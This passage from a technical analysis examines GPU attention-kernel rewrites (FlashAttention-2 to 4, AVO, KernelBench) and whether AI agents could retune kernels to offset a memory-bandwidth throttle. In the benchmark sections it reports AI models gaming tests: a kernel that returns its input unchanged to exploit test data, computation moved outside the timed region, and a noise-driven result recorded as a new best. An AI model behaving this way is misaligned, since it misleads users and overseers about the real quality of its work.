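Programmers have rewritten the FlashAttention kernel for each of these chips and published its speed before and after. The original 2022 version removed most of the DRAM traffic but left the A100's arithmetic units idle much of the time. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) ran 1.7 to 3 times as fast on the same chip and reached 73% of peak arithmetic throughput, so the original had probably reached about a third. The new version divided each sequence among more SMs and kept a block of queries in place while loading the keys and values in turn.

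On the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak, while good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80 to 90%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons: the kernel still used the A100's matrix instructions, and it did its work in sequence although the H100 can copy data and multiply matrices in the background.

Softmax made the second problem worse. Each SM computes exponentials in a separate unit that is far slower than the matrix units. With a head dimension of 128, the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications. If the two run one after the other, the matrix units are idle a third of the time.

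FlashAttention-3 assigned some warps to move data and split the rest into two groups that alternate, one computing softmax while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this alternation alone raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 trillion operations a second. With all the changes, the forward pass ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2's and reached 75% of the chip's peak speed.

The B200 shifted the balance again, because its exponential unit is no faster than the H100's. Zadouri and colleagues calculated how many cycles each resource needs for one tile of 128 queries by 128 keys, with a head dimension of 128.

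| Resource | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| Shared memory | 768 | 3,328 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |

In the forward pass, exponentials now take as long as the matrix arithmetic. FlashAttention-4 computes 10 to 25% of them with a polynomial on the general arithmetic units, which would otherwise be partly idle. After rounding to 16 bits, the polynomial is almost as accurate as the hardware exponential. The kernel also skips most of the rescaling in the running softmax. It rescales only when the row's maximum has risen enough to change the scale by more than a factor of 256, and corrects for the difference at the end.

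The backward-pass rewrite is the closest of the three to a response to a memory throttle, because shared memory is the bottleneck in that pass. Zadouri and colleagues moved intermediate results into tensor memory, a new 256 KB store in each SM of the B200. They also used a new mode in which two groups of threads share one multiplication, so each group loads only half of one input.

The table shows the share of each chip's peak arithmetic speed that was reached. The figures for the original FlashAttention and the B200 before the rewrite are rough, because they come from dividing the new kernel's best speed by its reported speed-ups. Triton is a higher-level language for GPU programs, and cuDNN is Nvidia's own library.

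| Chip and year announced | Before | After | Date of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020 | original FlashAttention, about a third | FlashAttention-2, 73% | July 2023 |
| H100, 2022 | FlashAttention-2, 35% | FlashAttention-3, 75% | July 2024 |
| B200, 2024 | Triton, about 30%; cuDNN 9.13, about 60% | FlashAttention-4, 71% | March 2026 |

The best kernels used to arrive slowly. The best H100 kernel came two years after the chip and a year after FlashAttention-2. Zadouri and colleagues submitted their paper, *FlashAttention-4*, on 5 March 2026, but they had released a first version of the code eight months before they announced the finished kernel in a post of the same name. By the time of the announcement, Nvidia's engineers had copied many of the kernel's techniques into cuDNN, which ran at about the same speed.

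In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) beat the new kernel by 7.3% on average in 24 tests on the B200, partly by removing the remaining rescaling from the main loop. The forward pass was 13% faster when every token attended to every other, but 1.5% slower when tokens attended only to earlier ones, as in language models.

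A kernel well tuned for one chip thus reached less than half of peak on the next, and a rewrite brought it back to about 75%. If a throttle caused the same kind of mismatch, retuning might double the speed. But these rewrites depended on new hardware, which throttling a chip does not add.

On the A100, each warp reads its own inputs, and a typical matrix kernel does 32 operations per byte read from shared memory. On the B200, one instruction multiplies a whole 128 by 128 tile and reads each input once, which gives 64 operations per byte, exactly what the chip needs to reach peak speed. Attention's second multiplication does 128 operations per byte because it takes one input from tensor memory instead. An A100 with a quarter of its shared-memory ports would also need 64, but its registers limit the kernel to about 45. Rewriting could raise the kernel from 50% of peak to 70% at best.

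### Speed-ups over slow code

AI systems can now do much of this work, but the reported speed-ups depend heavily on the code they start from. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test. It contains 250 tasks, each a piece of a neural network written in PyTorch, the most common library for building such networks. The AI system has to write a kernel that gives the same results faster.

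In the first results, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026). On tasks that chain several operations together, DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch 36% of the time with one attempt. That rose to 72% when it could see the results of each attempt and revise its code over ten rounds.

Newer models appeared to do much better until *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in the usual way of scoring them. The paper tested seven models on Nvidia's H200, giving each five tries per task.

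The first fault was a slow baseline. PyTorch was running 32-bit multiplications without the chip's matrix units, although changing one setting turns them on with little loss of accuracy. A generated kernel could look fast just by using those units.

The second fault was that all the inputs were between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the shape of the test data and returned its input unchanged. The answer was correct because the data contained no negative numbers, and the test recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

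With a fair baseline and more varied inputs, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, and no other model did better. The baseline accounted for most of the drop. On the chained tasks, changing the baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

Kernels with an average speedup below 1 can still help, because whoever runs the chips can keep PyTorch wherever it is faster. GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 52% of single operations, 65% of chains of operations and 32% of complete models. Chains leave more room for speedup than single operations because a language model can fuse their steps. Fusion speeds up a program only if memory traffic was the bottleneck, as Zhang and colleagues note. A bandwidth throttle should therefore make fusion more valuable.

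AI companies have run similar tests on their own models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the best speed-up on a hard kernel task and an estimate of how long a person would need to match it.

| | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| About 1 hour of human work | 4-fold |
| About 8 hours | 200-fold |
| About 40 hours | 300-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190-fold (427-fold with experimental tools) |
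| Claude Mythos Preview | 399-fold |

These speed-ups are large mostly because the starting code was slow. A person gets a 200-fold speed-up in the first day, and four more days add only another factor of 1.5. An operator whose code is already at the 40-hour level has little of this speed-up left to offset a throttle.

In a related test, the model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 17-fold for Opus 4.5 to 52-fold for Mythos Preview. Data Science Dojo reports a 70-fold speed-up for Mythos 5, which followed in June. Recent models have passed nearly all the thresholds in Anthropic's test suite, so it no longer measures how close they are to the company's researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists a different test, CoBench, for Claude Mythos 5.1.

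Mythos Preview also found ways to cheat. In the training test, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores.

Another episode in the same system card is more relevant to small gains. After finishing an optimisation for a user, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a faster time by chance. The typical time was 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded 7.473 as a new best. Noise alone produced this 1.4% improvement, which is as large as some of the gains researchers report over expert kernels.

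### Agents against expert kernels

Nvidia has run the most demanding test of AI-written kernels. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write an attention kernel for the B200. It compared the result with FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN, each the product of months of manual work on that chip.

Earlier systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve use a language model for one step of a fixed loop. The software picks earlier programs, the model writes a new variant, and the software scores it. AVO gives the whole loop to the agent, which reads documentation, profiles its own kernels, fixes errors and decides what to try next. If the agent gets stuck, a supervising process reviews its progress and suggests other directions.

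The agent worked for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. The last one reached 1,668 trillion operations a second, or 74% of peak. Chen and colleagues then applied the same method to other kernels.

| Kernel | Chip and search time | Compared with | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over earlier tokens only | B200, 7 days | cuDNN 9.19 | 0.4 to 3.5% |
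| The same | the same | FlashAttention-4 | 5.0 to 10.5% |
| Grouped-query attention | B200, 30 minutes more | cuDNN 9.19 | up to 7% |
| Triangle attention, for protein structures | B300, 7 days | Nvidia's cuEquivariance | about 5% |
| 4-bit matrix multiplication in groups | B200, 24 hours | OpenAI's Triton version | 10% |
| Sparse attention | B200, 24 hours | MiniMax's version | 49% |
| 8-bit mixture-of-experts layer | B200, 24 hours | FlashInfer-Bench reference | 60% |
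| Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention | B300, 7 days | Flash Linear Attention | up to 4.1 times as fast |

Rewriting produced small gains over kernels written by Nvidia's own engineers and mostly larger gains over kernels written by other experts. Popular kernels for popular chips have little room left for improvement, but newer and less common operations may have a lot.

The same contrast appears within a single library. The attention kernel's lead over cuDNN was at most 3.5% in the tests that guided the search. Across 80 combinations of batch size, text length and masking, the lead averaged 10%, and it was 24% with batches of eight very long texts. Nvidia had evidently tuned cuDNN less for those cases. The lead over FlashAttention-4 averaged only 3%.

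Chen and colleagues ran each measurement ten times, and the larger gains are well outside the noise, though some of the smaller ones are not. On shorter texts, the kernel was no faster than the alternatives when every token attended to every other.

With about 11 hours per task on an H100, the agent beat the reference kernel on 60% of grouped-query decode workloads but on only 10.5% of latent-attention prefill workloads. It did better than three older search methods, including an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and its kernels were on average 31% faster than those of the strongest of the three.

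Most of the improvements the agent found have little to do with memory traffic, because DRAM traffic was not the bottleneck. The largest removed a conditional branch from the rescaling step, which gained 8.1% when every token attends to every other. Another gained 2.1% by moving eight registers per thread from the warps that compute softmax to two other groups of warps, one of which had been spilling values into slower memory.

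Companies are starting to sell kernel rewriting as a service. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) describes one launched in November 2026, in which agents rewrite a customer's kernels and engineers approve each change. On AMD's MI355X, it produced up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU. Fewer programmers write for AMD's chips than for Nvidia's, so the existing kernels probably had more room for improvement.

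### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek has already had to adapt to a deliberate bandwidth limit, though on the links between chips and not on their memory. The H800 is a version of the H100 that complies with US export rules. Its NVLink connections, which join the eight GPUs in a server, carry 400 GB/s instead of 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's own account, describes three main responses:

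- **More network hardware.** Each server has eight InfiniBand cards, which connect it to other servers.
- **A different way of dividing the model.** Tensor parallelism splits every matrix multiplication among several GPUs, which then have to exchange results in every layer. DeepSeek avoided it in training and relied more on pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of GPUs its own set of layers. It still uses tensor parallelism for some inference, where it shortens the wait for each token.
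- **Overlap.** A schedule called DualPipe sends data to and from the experts while the GPUs compute attention and other experts.

Each GPU has one network card, which carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, so the cards replace only a small part of the 500 GB/s that each GPU lost. Most of the adaptation had to come from moving less data over NVLink and doing the remaining transfers while the GPU computed.

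The slower links meant more engineering work for DeepSeek and fewer ways to divide the model. Their overall effect is hard to measure because DeepSeek did not also train the model on H100s with full-speed links. Without that run there is no P_original, so nobody can calculate a recovered share.

The adapted system runs well. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each of DeepSeek's H800s processes about 4,000 prompt tokens a second, excluding cached tokens. DeepSeek runs prefill on groups of 32 GPUs and decode on groups of 144.

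The H800 is a poor guide to a run-time throttle for two reasons. Its interconnect bandwidth was cut by a factor of 2.25, and a larger cut could make the transfers take longer than the arithmetic, at which point overlap stops working. DeepSeek also knew about the limit before it designed the model, the training schedule and the cluster.

### Predicting the effect of an eightfold cut

None of these rewrites responded to a sudden cut in memory. They do give a range of speed-ups, which the formula for the recovered share can translate. If a throttle leaves a kernel with a fraction f of its speed and a rewrite makes it g times as fast,

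recovered share = f × (g − 1) / (1 − f)

The table applies this to two kernels. A fully bandwidth-limited kernel keeps 12.5% of its speed. The simulated prefill kernel kept 20% under the L2 capacity throttle and 34% under the L2 bandwidth throttle.

| Gain from rewriting | 12.5% of speed left | 20% left | 34% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold, as for AVO against FlashAttention-4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
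| 1.5-fold, as for AVO on less-tuned kernels | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 2-fold, as for FlashAttention-3 on the H100 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The first row probably understates how much rewriting could offset a throttle. An attention kernel that already reaches 74% of peak can't become more than 1.35 times as fast at the same precision, so any gain on the full chip has to be small. That gain doesn't measure how well the kernel would suit a chip with less memory. The third row measures a mismatch between a kernel and a new chip, which is closer to what a throttle causes, but it includes the benefit of new hardware.

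In theory, rewriting could gain more than any of these rows show. Under the L2 capacity throttle, the lower bound suggests that a well-ordered kernel could recover almost all of its speed, which would require a fivefold gain. The closest gain over expert code is 4.1-fold, for Gated DeltaNet, whose baseline was clearly poor. A kernel tuned for a 40 MB cache might perform just as poorly with a 5 MB one. If the main problem were SMs drifting out of step, fixing that could bring most of the gain at once. AVO also improved in a few jumps, separated by long stretches without progress.

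These results are least informative about decode under a bandwidth throttle. The FlashAttention work and most of AVO's tests deal with training and prefill. A large gain in decode would only mean that the old kernel had been taking much longer than the minimum time memory bandwidth allows.

There is stronger evidence that agents can adapt kernels quickly. Experts took a year or more to produce the best kernel for a new chip, while AVO's agent took a week, and then half an hour to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention. Running more agents for longer still helps. For grouped-query decode on the H100, a single 24-hour run produced a kernel that took 18.4 microseconds. Eight agents that shared their results over 32 hours got the time down to 14.7 microseconds, using up to 256 GPU-hours.

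A throttle that lasts for weeks would therefore leave plenty of time for retuning, and one that lasts for hours might leave enough for simpler changes, such as a new tile size or order. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, and these should need less time. But the agent learns from timed runs, so a throttle that changed its setting every few hours could make it start again with a different bottleneck.

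Researchers could replace most of this guesswork with one experiment. They would have the same agent write the best kernel it can for a full chip and for a chip with an eighth of the L2 capacity or bandwidth, then run both kernels on the throttled chip. The difference in speed would show how much of the throttle rewriting can offset, excluding gains that optimization would also have produced on the full chip.
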